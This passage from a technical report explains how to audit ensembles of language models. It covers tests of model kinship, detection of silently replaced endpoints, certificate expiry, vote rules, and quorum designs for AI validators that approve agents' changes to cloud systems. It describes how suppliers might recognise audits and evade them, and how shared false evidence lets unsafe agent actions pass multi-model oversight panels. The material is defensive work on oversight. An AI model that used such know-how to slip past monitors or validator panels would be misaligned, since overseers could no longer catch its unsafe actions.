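Nogueira and colleagues provide some direct evidence that ordinary questions can understate shared failures. They tested the programs separately on typical inputs and on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. Their score for shared failures rose from 2.04 on typical inputs to 3.39 on edge cases. Part of this rise is an artefact, because the score grows with the number of tests and there were about twice as many edge cases. Converting the averages into ordinary correlations gives a much smaller increase, from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. But programs from the same model also became more alike relative to programs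 from different models, and that gap grew by about half even after the conversion.

This suggests that a common origin matters most on unusual inputs, which a test set is least likely to contain. The evidence comes from programs written by one model, so it is uncertain how far it applies to a base model and a fine-tuned version of it.

It still justifies running both kinds of test and treating their results differently. If two members share many errors on questions like those the ensemble will face, the auditor should count them as dependent, even if every kinship test finds no link between them. If they share few errors but have a common base or teacher, that result applies only to the kinds of question tested, and the auditor should try harder and less familiar questions before relying on it elsewhere.

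## Set an expiry date and catch replaced models

A test result can go out of date in two ways. An endpoint may start serving another checkpoint, so the model the auditor tested is no longer in the ensemble. Or a developer may release a model that the reference library lacked, such as the common base of two members that had seemed unrelated. The result needs a separate time-to-live (TTL) for each, because endpoints and libraries change at different rates and need different fixes.

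### How often endpoints change

Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, monitored several hosts of one open model, Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct. In November 2025, they detected no change at the endpoint run by Moonshot, which made the model, but detected one in nearly every check of DeepInfra's endpoint. In December, they detected a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. A change in behaviour is therefore a reason to check which model is answering, but it doesn't show that the checkpoint has changed.

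The largest count comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. For more than four months, they sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They found 37 suspected changes in a combined 42.8 years of observation, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year. They detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints over a combined 6.9 years, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.43 a year (at 95% confidence).

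These rates probably miss many small changes, because the researchers counted only jumps of at least 12 standard deviations. They also couldn't find out what had changed. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) later found more frequent changes. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, they checked 53 mostly inexpensive endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. Their rule required at least four stable days on either side of a change, so they could detect changes on only about 15 of the 23 days. Eight changes across 53 endpoints in 15 days is roughly one change per endpoint every 100 days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight, in which the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

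Some model names are meant to point to different versions over time. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten releases in nineteen months. All nine developers it examined offer dated or versioned names, but only two publish a list of the versions their general names currently point to, and none gives outsiders a way to verify which version is running. An ensemble should therefore use versioned names where it can, but the auditor still has to monitor those models for changes.

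### Detecting a change

Leshin and colleagues' system, Stability Monitor, compares an endpoint with its own past answers:

1. Choose a fixed set of prompts and collect repeated answers to each, using 800 short requests in total. Keep only the first token of each answer and convert it into an embedding. This is the baseline fingerprint.
2. Collect a new fingerprint in the same way every few hours.
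3. For each prompt, calculate the energy distance between the old and new embeddings, and add up the distances over all the prompts.
4. Pool the old and new embeddings for each prompt, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculate the total. Repeat this many times. The *p*-value is the share of random splits with a total at least as large as the real one.
5. Combine the *p*-values since the baseline into one measure of evidence. If it passes a threshold, record a change and make the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

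The energy distance is

2 · E‖*X* − *Y*‖ − E‖*X* − *X*′‖ − E‖*Y* − *Y*′‖,

where *X* and *X*′ are random draws from the old answers, *Y* and *Y*′ are random draws from the new ones, and E is the average. Suppose that the embedding is a single number, 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". If an endpoint used to give each answer half the time and now always says "yes", the distance is 1 − 0.5 − 0, or 0.5. If it still gives each answer half the time, the distance is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5, or 0.

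Step 5 is necessary because a daily test with a 1% false-positive rate would almost certainly raise a false alarm within a year. Leshin and colleagues avoid this with e-values, measures of evidence that average at most 1 when nothing has changed. If the e-values are combined properly, the combined value has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 by accident, however often the monitor checks.

The researchers tested the system on models they hosted themselves, changing the model family, version, serving software, numerical precision or temperature. It detected every change at the next fingerprint except a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints. It raised no false alarms, but the published account doesn't include the total number of trials.

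One cheaper monitor, by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, uses prompts for which two possible first tokens of the answer are almost tied at the lowest temperature. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie, so the endpoint stops alternating between the two tokens. The check needs five such prompts with three answers each, and running it hourly would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. They found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

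These monitors detect a change but don't identify the model the endpoint is now running. After an alarm, the auditor should run an identity test and, if the model is new, repeat the kinship tests.

### From a rate of change to an expiry date

Suppose that changes arrive at random at an average rate of *c* per day. The chance of no change in *t* days is then e^(−*ct*). If the auditor accepts a chance *d* that the endpoint has changed unnoticed by the end of the period, the longest acceptable period solves 1 − e^(−*ct*) = *d*, which gives

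TTL = −ln(1 − *d*) / *c*.

With one change every 90 days on average and a *d* of 5%, the TTL is 0.0513 × 90, or 4.6 days. The measured rates give:

| Endpoint | Average time between changes | TTL at 5% | TTL at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 189 endpoints | 425 days | 22 days | 4.3 days |
| Fireworks endpoints in the same study | 166 days | 8.5 days | 1.7 days |
| The 53 inexpensive endpoints | About 100 days | 5.1 days | 1.0 day |
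| "deepseek-chat" | About 60 days | 3.1 days | 0.6 days |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a certificate that relied on one test and no monitoring should expire within about three weeks.

An ensemble changes more often than any one of its members. If five endpoints each change every 90 days on average, the ensemble changes every 18 days on average, and the chance that at least one member has changed reaches 5% after 22 hours.

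The rate is also uncertain. If an auditor sees no change in 90 days, the true rate could still be as high as one change every 30 days (at 95% confidence), which would reduce the TTL to 1.5 days. It is safer to start from a published rate for similar endpoints and lengthen the TTL only after a long stable record.

### Daily checks between full tests

Full kinship tests every few days would be expensive. A cheap daily identity check can catch most replacements, so that the full test has to cover only the ones the check misses. If the check misses a share *m* of replacements, and the full test runs every *T* days, the requirement becomes

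*c* · [1 + *m*(*T* − 1)] = −ln(1 − *d*).

The 1 in the brackets is the day since the last check, when any replacement would still be unnoticed. The rest covers earlier replacements that the check missed, assuming the worst case, in which a replacement that passes one check also passes every later one.

Bruckner's 240-query one-word check has a miss rate, *m*, of 9.5% at its equal error rate. With one change every 90 days and a *d* of 5%, the full test can then run every 39 days instead of every 4.6. For five such members with a combined limit of 5%, a daily check is slightly too infrequent on its own. Hourly checks with the same miss rate would allow nine days between full tests.

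At the same error rate, the check would also wrongly reject an unchanged endpoint about once every ten days. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed check with more queries before suspending a member, or combine the daily results as Stability Monitor does.

A missed replacement does the most harm when the new model duplicates another member. In the earlier five-member example, duplication raised the majority's error from 5.8% to 10.4%. An ensemble that answers 1,000 questions a day would then make about 46 more mistakes each day, or about 1,800 over 39 days. A given member has about a 4% chance of a missed replacement in that period, and most replacements won't duplicate another member. An unrelated replacement of equal accuracy wouldn't harm the vote. A buyer can use these figures to decide whether more frequent full tests are worth their price.

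### When changes don't arrive at random

The formula assumes that a change is equally likely on any day, which isn't true of scheduled releases. If a developer replaces its model on a known date every 90 days, the risk is close to zero for 89 days and the change is certain on the 90th. For a test run two days before the release, the formula would give a TTL of 4.6 days, and the result would be out of date for more than half of that time. The certificate should therefore expire on the formula's date or the date of the next announced release or retirement, whichever comes first.

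Several hosts can also change a model at around the same time. In January 2026, Together AI redirected DeepSeek-V3-0324 to a later version, and Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detected changes to the same model at two other hosts that may have been similar swaps. Adding up the members' separate rates of change would not account for several members changing in the same week.

Some endpoints have no useful rate of change. Nearly every check of the DeepInfra endpoint detected a change, perhaps because the host sent requests to several kinds of hardware. An endpoint whose answers depend on how busy the host is could pass every check at night and behave differently at midday. Checking at varying times of day helps, but if an endpoint never settles, a buyer may do better to replace it.

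### When the reference library ages

A new release can't change whether two existing checkpoints are related, so direct comparisons between members don't go out of date unless a member changes. New models do date any conclusion that depends on the library, such as a family label, a search for possible ancestors or a result like "no teacher found among these candidates".

No library can include every model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, but most fine-tuned copies matter little here. The important additions are new base models and likely teachers, and these also appear often. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) lists Kimi K3, two DeepSeek models and Grok 4.7 among the releases between 17 July and 21 September 2026, an average of one every 16 or 17 days from three developers.

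The TTL formula also works here if *c* is the rate of releases that would change a verdict. Suppose one in 20 releases would do so. At this pace, that is one every 330 days, and a 5% limit gives a TTL of 17 days. The one-in-20 figure is an assumption, which an auditor could replace by recording how often library updates change past verdicts.

Renewing a library result takes less work than renewing an endpoint result. If the auditor has kept each member's answers and the member hasn't changed, only the new reference models need to answer the prompts. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) propose a similar arrangement for an audit service, where a background job periodically refreshes the reference models and thresholds, and each audit uses the latest version.

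### Events that end validity at once

Some events make the remaining days on a certificate irrelevant:

| Event | What the auditor should renew |
|---|---|
| A new version string, or a general name that points to a new version | All tests involving that member |
| A new provider or route | The identity test, and the kinship tests if it fails |
| A changed system prompt | Answer-based fingerprints and the record of shared errors |
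| A newly published close relative of a member | Library comparisons for that member, and any family label based on them |
| An alarm from the change detector | The identity test, then whatever the cause requires |

In an ensemble of five, each member belongs to four of the ten pairs, so replacing one leaves the other six results standing.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proposes a similar rule for AI agents. Each agent's certificate is tied to a particular model and set of tools, and any change to either invalidates the certificate until someone reauthorises it. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to disclose changes to system prompts, safety filters, document retrieval, routing, tools, computing budgets and tokenizers. Until providers have to do so, a buyer can require the same disclosures in the contract.

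Response data may reveal an undisclosed model change. Some APIs return a "system fingerprint" with each answer, which usually changes when the model does. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, track it together with the number of cached tokens, because switching models resets the cache. The service being tested supplies both values, so a constant fingerprint is weak evidence that the model hasn't changed.

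A fixed version string doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) used a Claude model whose weights and configuration, according to Anthropic, don't change under the same name. In June, the model reasoned before answering in 59% of trials. When the researchers later raised the reasoning setting to recover that behaviour, the model reasoned first in every trial. Such a change doesn't alter the model's ancestry, but it could alter which questions the model gets wrong, so the record of shared errors may need updating sooner than the kinship tests.

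Identity checks have to allow for drift in a model's answers. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots rate the same presidential actions repeatedly in autumn 2026. After 25 days, the scores of the Gemini and Claude models had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points. Different models' scores on the same day differed by 0.67 to 0.88 points, so the models were still recognisable, but only by a narrow margin.

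### Suppliers with a reason to substitute

The changes described so far could all be innocent, but a host can also save money by charging for a large model and running a smaller one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of replacing Llama-3.1-405B with the 70B version or with a lower-precision copy of the 405B model.

The evidence of replaced models is strongest for unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints from three "shadow APIs", which resell access to commercial models without documenting where they send requests. Eleven failed an identity test. At two of the three resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" gave answers most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. In trials with known models, the identity test missed 5% of substitutions and raised false alarms on 3% of honest endpoints. A second test,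 which compares the overall spread of answers, missed 19% of substitutions. The researchers warn that an endpoint that passes once may not stay consistent.

A supplier can also swap the model on only some requests, which is harder to notice. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tests for this when the claimed model's weights are public. The auditor runs a local copy and uses it to score how improbable each of the endpoint's answers is compared with the model's typical answers. Honest hosts use different settings, which shift all the scores in a batch together, so the method first finds the temperature that best cancels the shift. It then counts the answers whose improbability is still more than three standard deviations above typical.

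The test's highest false-alarm rate across 26 honest endpoints was 6.9%. When a substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the median detection rate across 16 combinations of model and settings was 99%, and 13 of the combinations had a rate of at least 69%. The test did worst when the substitute was a predecessor of the claimed model. With ordinary user settings, it never detected Qwen3.6-27B, served from its developer's own platform, answering a tenth of the requests in place of Qwen3.8-27B, even with 400 requests.

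The harm to an ensemble grows with the share of requests answered by a substitute model. If one member passes a tenth of its questions to a copy of another member, the majority's error rate in the five-member example rises only from 5.8% to about 6.3%. The auditor can therefore choose the smallest share worth catching and send enough probes to detect it.

#### Everyday probes

A supplier that can recognise the audit could serve the right model only to the auditor. Fixed probes, such as a single letter or a request for a random number, do little to prevent this. The auditor should use new questions that resemble the ensemble's ordinary work, and send them at unpredictable times through the buyer's normal account. API-TAIL suits these questions because it can score an answer to any prompt. For a closed model, the auditor can send the same questions to the developer's own endpoint and compare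 the answers.

Zhou shows how much a run of clean checks can establish. If *n* randomly chosen answers all pass, the share of substituted answers is at most

1 − *α*^(1/*n*)

with confidence 1 − *α*. At 95% confidence, 59 clean checks limit the share to 5%, and 299 limit it to 1%. The calculation assumes that every check would expose a substituted answer and that the supplier treats the checks like any other request. A test that sometimes misses needs more.

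The buyer may not have permission to test the models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use broadly enough to discourage outside tests. The buyer should secure a right to test in the contract, without agreeing to announce the tests in advance.

### Signed weights, attestation and proofs

Technical evidence from the supplier can cover requests that probes don't sample. The simplest kind is a signature on the weights. The developer calculates a hash of the weights file, a short string that changes if any part of the file does, and signs it. Anyone with the file can then confirm that the developer released it, but the signature doesn't show that a remote endpoint has loaded that file.

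Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, proposes a chain of signatures that runs from the training data through the weights and the deployment to each answer, with the keys that sign answers replaced at least monthly. The proposal was an individual draft that expired in October 2026. A signature on an answer is weak evidence when it comes from the supplier alone because, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, it is a statement by the party whose cheating the buyer wants to detect.

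Hardware attestation moves that trust to the maker of the chip. The host runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the machine can't read or alter. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the exchange:

1. The buyer sends a new random number.
2. The protected hardware calculates a hash of the code it has loaded.
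3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key built into the hardware.
4. The buyer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

The random number prevents the host from replaying an old attestation. But a hash of the code identifies the model only if the code restricts which weights it will accept. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a system in which the attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights, tokenizer and configuration, and checks the downloaded files against them before loading the model. The attestation should also be tied to the buyer's encrypted connection, because otherwise a gateway could show a valid attestation from one machine and send the questions to another.

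*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) warns that attestation identifies code without showing that the code is harmless, and that physical attacks can still extract secrets from protected hardware. Few buyers can also get attestation. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the large cloud companies rent out suitable machines, but Google's and Amazon's main model APIs don't offer attested answers, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a service.

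Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. In Song's design, the supplier publishes a commitment to its weights and settings, then later proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation behind an answer match that commitment. But at the default settings, a supplier could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. One proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so for now the method suits occasional checks better than checking every answer.

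Attestation, where available, largely solves the problem of ageing endpoints. The buyer can request a new attestation for each session, and an unchanged hash shows that the weights haven't changed, even if the developer never publishes them. For open models, the hash also links the endpoint to the exact files the auditor examined in a weight test.

Attestation doesn't show how a model was trained, so two attested checkpoints can still share a base or a teacher. Sharif's chain includes a signed list of training documents, but the signature shows only what the developer declared, not that the list is complete. Attestation can keep a kinship result valid for longer, but someone still has to run the kinship test, and its library comparisons still go out of date.

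## Write the certificate and decide how many votes count

A diversity certificate collects the results of all these tests in one dated record, so the buyer can decide how many votes the ensemble really has. No published scheme seems to combine a family fingerprint, a confidence floor and a time-to-live. *The Honest Quorum Problem*, by He and Yu, comes closest. It proposes a "risk profile" for panels of AI validators, models that vote on whether to allow a change to a computer system. The profile is a signed record of the panel's members, the tasks it covers, its estimated error limits and an expiry date, typically 30 days away. It records where each model came from but includes no test of whether the models are related. DFPE, Cohen and colleagues' method for choosing ensemble members, fingerprints models but doesn't establish their ancestry or set an expiry date.

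The certificate described here therefore combines parts that researchers have tested separately. Nobody has tested the whole.

### What the certificate contains

| Field | What the auditor records |
|---|---|
| Endpoints and settings | Each member's host, model version, temperature, reasoning mode, system prompt and tools |
| Evidence of origin | Declared parents and teachers, and the documents or attestations that support them |
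| Tests and library | The version and cut-offs of each test, and the date of the reference library |
| Verdict for each pair | "Related", "undecided" or "no relation found" for each kind of relation, with the test's error rates and the assumed prior |
| Co-failure by task | The number of questions, and how often each member, each pair and the majority were wrong |
| Expiry | Separate dates for endpoint and library results, and the events that end validity at once |
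| Not tested | Relations, tasks and shared inputs that nobody checked |

The host belongs in the first field because it can change the answers even when there is almost no randomness in sampling. Bruckner found that, at a temperature of 0, 90.4% of model-prompt combinations always produced the same answer from a given host. Pooling answers from different hosts lowered the figure to 84.5%.

Each verdict needs the error rate for the question it answers. Bruckner's one-word test is much better at checking a model's identity than at assigning its family, so printing the identity error rate beside a family label would make the label look much more reliable than it is.

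The certificate also needs to state the scope of the co-failure results. He and Yu point out that an average over routine tasks no longer holds if an adversary can choose the questions, and that a few hundred examples can't support a claim about one-in-a-million failures.

Their 30-day expiry is too long for an ensemble of remote endpoints. If five endpoints each change every 425 days on average, the chance that at least one changes within 30 days is about 30%. He and Yu would revoke the profile as soon as a model's version changes, but that works only if someone notices the change. The log of changes and stable periods that Leshin and colleagues propose would give the auditor a better basis for setting the expiry date. The certificate should also state what happens when it expires. He and Yu suggest requiring more votes for approval or sending decisions to a person until someone repeats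 the tests.

For the last field, the auditor can use Ghanem's six kinds of shared dependency as a checklist: training data, lineage, training procedure, the tools and prompts around a model, its method of checking, and the standard it checks against. Kinship tests cover only lineage, so the other five belong under "not tested" unless the auditor has separate evidence about them.

### An ensemble of five

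Suppose a buyer runs three open models, A, B and E, on its own machines, and uses two closed models, C and D, through their developers' endpoints. Each model is wrong on 20% of yes-or-no questions. The developers have all supplied training records, which list A as the base of B and show no other links. The auditor can't fully verify the records, so it assigns each of the other pairs a 10% prior probability of being related.

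The auditor compares the open models by unit matching. For the seven pairs that include a closed model, the auditor measures the distance between answer fingerprints and applies the cut-offs of 0.32 and 0.445 from the earlier bell-curve example.

| Pairs | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Unit matching, *p* below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | Related |
| A–E, B–E | Unit matching, *p* of 0.41 and 0.63 | No relation found |
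| A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E | Distances from 0.46 to 0.53 | No relation found |
| C–D | Distance of 0.39 | Undecided |

Each of the six pairs cleared by distance has a 0.37% chance of being related. The other two cleared pairs each have a chance of up to about 0.5%, if unit matching detects as few as 96% of related pairs and has a false-positive rate of 1%. The total risk of a missed relation is at most about 3.2%, below the 5% limit used earlier.

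The undecided pair, C and D, has a 7.6% chance of being related. That is too high to ignore, so the auditor treats them as related. Three groups remain: A with B, C with D, and E alone.

If each group has one vote, the majority is wrong when at least two groups are wrong. The probability is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 for exactly two and 0.2³ for all three, or 10.4% in total. The buyer is paying for five models but should plan for this error rate, not the 5.8% that a majority vote of five independent models would have.

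Even the 10.4% figure holds only if the groups err independently. In the earlier example where half the questions are hard for every model, the majority vote of three members would be wrong about 14% of the time. The certificate should therefore show the majority's measured error rate on each task beside the calculated one.

The expiry date depends on C and D, because the other three models change only when the buyer changes them. If C and D each change every 425 days on average, a 5% limit on the chance that either has changed gives a time-to-live of 10.9 days.

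This example assumes a better answer-based test than any described so far. With LLM DNA's error rates on LeaFBench, a pair that the test didn't flag would still have a 7.4% chance of being related. That is too high to clear any of the six pairs that the example cleared by distance. C would be undecided with every other member, which would put all five members in one group. Avoiding this with the same test would require training records good enough to bring the prior below about 1%.

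### How the groups should vote

The simplest rule is to keep only the most accurate member of each group. Other rules may do better, depending on how often related members make the same mistakes. The table shows the wrong-majority rate at two extremes, when related members err independently and when they always agree. It covers the ensemble above and another in which A, B and C form one group. In every case, the groups err independently and ties are broken at random.

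| Vote rule | Two pairs and E: independent | Two pairs and E: always agree | A, B and C together: independent | A, B and C together: always agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chosen member per group | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Equal votes for all five | 5.8% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 20% |
| One vote per group, split equally among its members | 8.9% | 10.4% | 7.3% | 10.4% |

If the five members include two related pairs, letting all five vote is never worse than choosing one member per group, because neither pair has a majority. Choosing one per group does let the buyer pay for three models instead of five. If three members are related, equal votes could leave the ensemble no better than a single model, so splitting one vote among the three is safer. On questions with more than two options, even a pair can win with a shared wrong answer if the other three members all give different answers.

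The buyer can therefore use the number of groups to decide what error rate to plan for, but needs more than that number to decide which models should vote. The most important rule is that no group should hold a majority of the votes.

#### Evidence from image questions

Bugaud tested several such rules on 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight architectural lines, with five from the same line. Errors had an average correlation of 0.67 within a line and 0.53 between lines. The baseline was a vote that gave more weight to more accurate models.

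One alternative was to vote within each line and then among the lines. On the VQAv2 benchmark, the best model was right and the majority wrong on 2.5% of questions. The two-stage vote raised accuracy on these questions from 0% to 26%, but Bugaud selected them because the majority had failed, so a different rule could only match or improve on 0%. On the 48% of questions that Bugaud classed as easy, the two-stage vote lowered accuracy by 1.5 points. Across all the questions, the gains and losses nearly cancel out.

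A version that gave stronger lines more influence gained 0.5 points on VQAv2 but lost 0.6 on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images. Two of the models were right less than half the time on TextVQA. One of them was the only model in its line, so its answer counted as the whole line's vote.

Bugaud's softer rule divides each model's weight by the size of its line raised to the power 0.4, and gives more weight to lines with a strong best member. Before the adjustment for accuracy, a line of five models counts for about 2.6 votes. This rule beat the baseline on all three benchmarks, but only by 0.17 to 0.31 points, so a buyer shouldn't expect regrouping the votes to improve average accuracy much.

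#### Replacing a member or accepting the risk

Replacing a related member can help more, although one replacement may help less than expected. Suppose the buyer replaces B with an unrelated model, F. The ensemble now has four groups, so its four votes can tie. If it breaks ties at random, the error rate is still 10.4%. If it refers ties to a person instead, it answers 2.7% of questions wrongly and refers 15.4%.

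The buyer could also let all five members vote and accept the risk that C and D are related. The error rate would be 5.8% if they are independent and at most 10.4% if they aren't. With a 7.6% chance that they are related, the expected rate is at most 6.1%. Replacing D as well would lower it to 5.8%, which may not be worth the trouble. If the buyer keeps all five, the certificate should still list the pair as undecided, name the person who accepted the risk, and give 10.4% as the highest error rate the ensemble could have.

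### Chains of resemblance

Sometimes models A and C both resemble B but not each other. One of the verdicts may be wrong, or B may derive from both A and C. A developer could have merged A and C to make B, or started from C's weights and trained on A's outputs, as DeepSeek did when it distilled R1 into Qwen models. Shared pretraining alone doesn't normally produce this pattern, because a common base would make all three similar.

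The cautious approach is to put A, B and C in one group, but only because B is related to both A and C. If D and E are unrelated to the others, replacing B with another unrelated model gives five separate members and an error rate of 5.8%. Replacing A would leave B and C related.

Dropping B without replacing it may raise the error rate very little. Suppose B copies A on half of the questions and C on the other half. The five-member vote is then wrong 10.4% of the time, the same as a vote of the four remaining members with ties broken at random.

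Chains of undecided pairs can make groups far too large. If A–B, B–C, C–D and D–E are all undecided, the cautious rule puts all five members in one group. But if each pair independently has a 7.6% chance of being related, there is a 73% chance that none of the four is related. The certificate should therefore list the verdicts behind each group, so that the buyer can see which pairs to investigate further. Finding that B–C or C–D is unrelated would split the group most evenly.

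### Approval rules that require diversity

Several proposals from 2026 would make diversity a condition for accepting a joint decision. The ones discussed here all come from Jun He and Deying Yu of OpenKedge, who write about AI agents that manage cloud systems. A bad decision there might delete a company's only backup.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that chooses validators partly by how often they have failed together. It builds a panel one member at a time, and a candidate can join only if its failure correlation with every existing member is below a limit, which is stricter for riskier proposed changes. Without better evidence, the system treats the failures of two models from the same family as highly correlated, up to a correlation of 1. If it can't form an acceptable panel, it rejects the change or escalates the decision. Under these rules, A and B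 couldn't serve together unless measurements showed that their errors were different enough.

He and Yu tested a prototype on 500 synthetic scenarios, using 100 to calibrate it. On the remaining scenarios with a clear right answer, the approval rates for unsafe changes were:

| Method | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% |
| Panel with one underlying model | 21.0% |
| The proposing agent checking its own work | 18.5% |
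| Full system without the diversity requirement | 6.9% |
| Full system | 0.3% |

The full system's 0.3% is about two approvals in 600 trials. The system also rejected fewer safe changes than the self-checking agent (3.1% against 8.7%).

The comparison with the one-model panel probably overstates the benefit of diversity. That panel used only a compact model, while the full system could also use two frontier models, so some of the improvement may come from stronger members. Unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% when every validator had a generic role instead of a specialist one such as security auditor or database administrator. He and Yu wrote the scenarios and checked the labels themselves. In a separate simulation where validators' failures were perfectly correlated, the system approved 8.4% of unsafe changes.

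#### Limiting the votes behind a wrong answer

The model in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, which He and Yu call Epistemic Byzantine Fault Tolerance, starts from the number of votes that a wrong proposal could attract. Let *f* be the largest number of validators that an attacker might control, and *e* the largest number of the others that might endorse the same wrong proposal, at a chosen level of confidence. The number of approvals required, *q*, must then satisfy

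*q* > *f* + *e*.

The panel must also be able to approve good proposals. If it has *N* members and up to *u* honest ones might reject a good proposal or fail to answer, *q* can be at most *N* − *f* − *u*. Requiring *q* > (*N* + *f*)/2 prevents the panel from approving two conflicting proposals.

In an example from He and Yu, an attacker might control one of seven validators. If the seven are copies of one model, with *e* = 5 and *u* = 2, the panel needs seven approvals to be safe but can count on only four, so no threshold works. For a mixed panel with *e* = 2 and *u* = 1, a threshold of five meets all the conditions.

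Using different models counts only if measurements show that it reduces *e* or *u*. He and Yu also prove that if copies of one model can reach the threshold alone, the chance of a wrong approval is at least the chance that they all fail together, no matter how many more copies you add.

This proposal is only a design. The theorems follow from its assumptions, but the numbers in the example are invented, and He and Yu outline experiments without reporting results.

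A higher threshold does reduce errors in the ensemble of five. Suppose A and B always agree, as do C and D, and the buyer requires four votes out of five. A wrong answer then passes only if both pairs are wrong, which happens 4% of the time, compared with 10.4% under a simple majority. But the ensemble reaches no decision on 32% of questions.

### Different models, same evidence

Even unrelated models can fail together if they all receive the same false information. In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) define an "epistemic fault domain" as the set of reviewers that one fault can affect. They count the smallest number of faults that could affect enough reviewers to approve a decision. If approval takes three votes out of five and three reviewers rely on the same outdated monitoring data, the count is one.

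Adding reviewers without raising the threshold can't increase this number, because the original three can still approve the decision. To increase it, the buyer has to give some reviewers different sources or require more votes. When a reviewer's sources are unknown, He and Yu assume they are shared, much as a cautious auditor treats undecided pairs as related.

They simulated panels in which two of three reviewers had to approve, and introduced a fault into one source of evidence:

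| Panel | Unsafe decisions approved |
|---|---|
| One model, shared evidence | 97.3% |
| Three models, shared evidence | 96.8% |
| One model, separate evidence | 6.7% |
| Three models, separate evidence | 6.7% |

These figures come from simulated reviewers that failed at preset rates, not from language models. The comparison also left out faults that would affect every copy of one model, so it excluded the main benefit of using different models. The figures therefore don't show that using different models is useless, but they do illustrate how little that diversity helps when the shared evidence is false and nearly convincing enough to fool every reviewer.

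He and Yu also prepared a benchmark of 120 tasks for real models, but they report no results from it. In one task, an agent proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy, but network records and the database's own status show active connections. Three different models that see only the monitoring report may all approve the deletion.

Suppose all three groups in the ensemble of five use the same search index. A single false page could then mislead all of them. Giving E a separate index wouldn't solve the problem, because the other two groups would still form a majority. Each group would need its own source so that no single false source could decide the vote. Separate indexes help only if they don't copy the same page, so the auditor should trace sources to their origins, as with models.

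In *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) go further and don't count the models' votes at all. Models can propose explanations and actions, but a conventional program checks each argument and counts the physically separate sources that support it. The program allows an action only if it would be safe under every explanation that the evidence hasn't ruled out. For example, if a database stops responding, it may have crashed or only lost its connection. Promoting a backup is safe in the first case, but in the second it could leave two databases acting as the main one.

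In an early pilot with five models and 40 cases, strict checking blocked every unsafe action, but also blocked the repair in all 19 cases that needed one. He and Yu then let models correct rejected arguments and request more measurements. They report that the system approved no unsafe actions when its assumptions held, in tests that included live language models and a real database cluster. They labelled the benchmarks themselves and haven't yet tested the strongest form of protection on a physical switch to a backup database.

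The paper also gives a reason to collect votes before the members see one another's answers. In its model of a debate, each member moves part of the way towards the group's average in every round. If each moves 30% of the way and nothing else changes their views, the variance of their disagreement falls to 49% (0.7²) of its initial value after one round and to about 3% after five. The effective number of members approaches one, even if they began with fairly independent errors. A certificate based on separate answers therefore doesn't cover an ensemble whose members discuss the question first, and the auditor should record which procedure the buyer uses.
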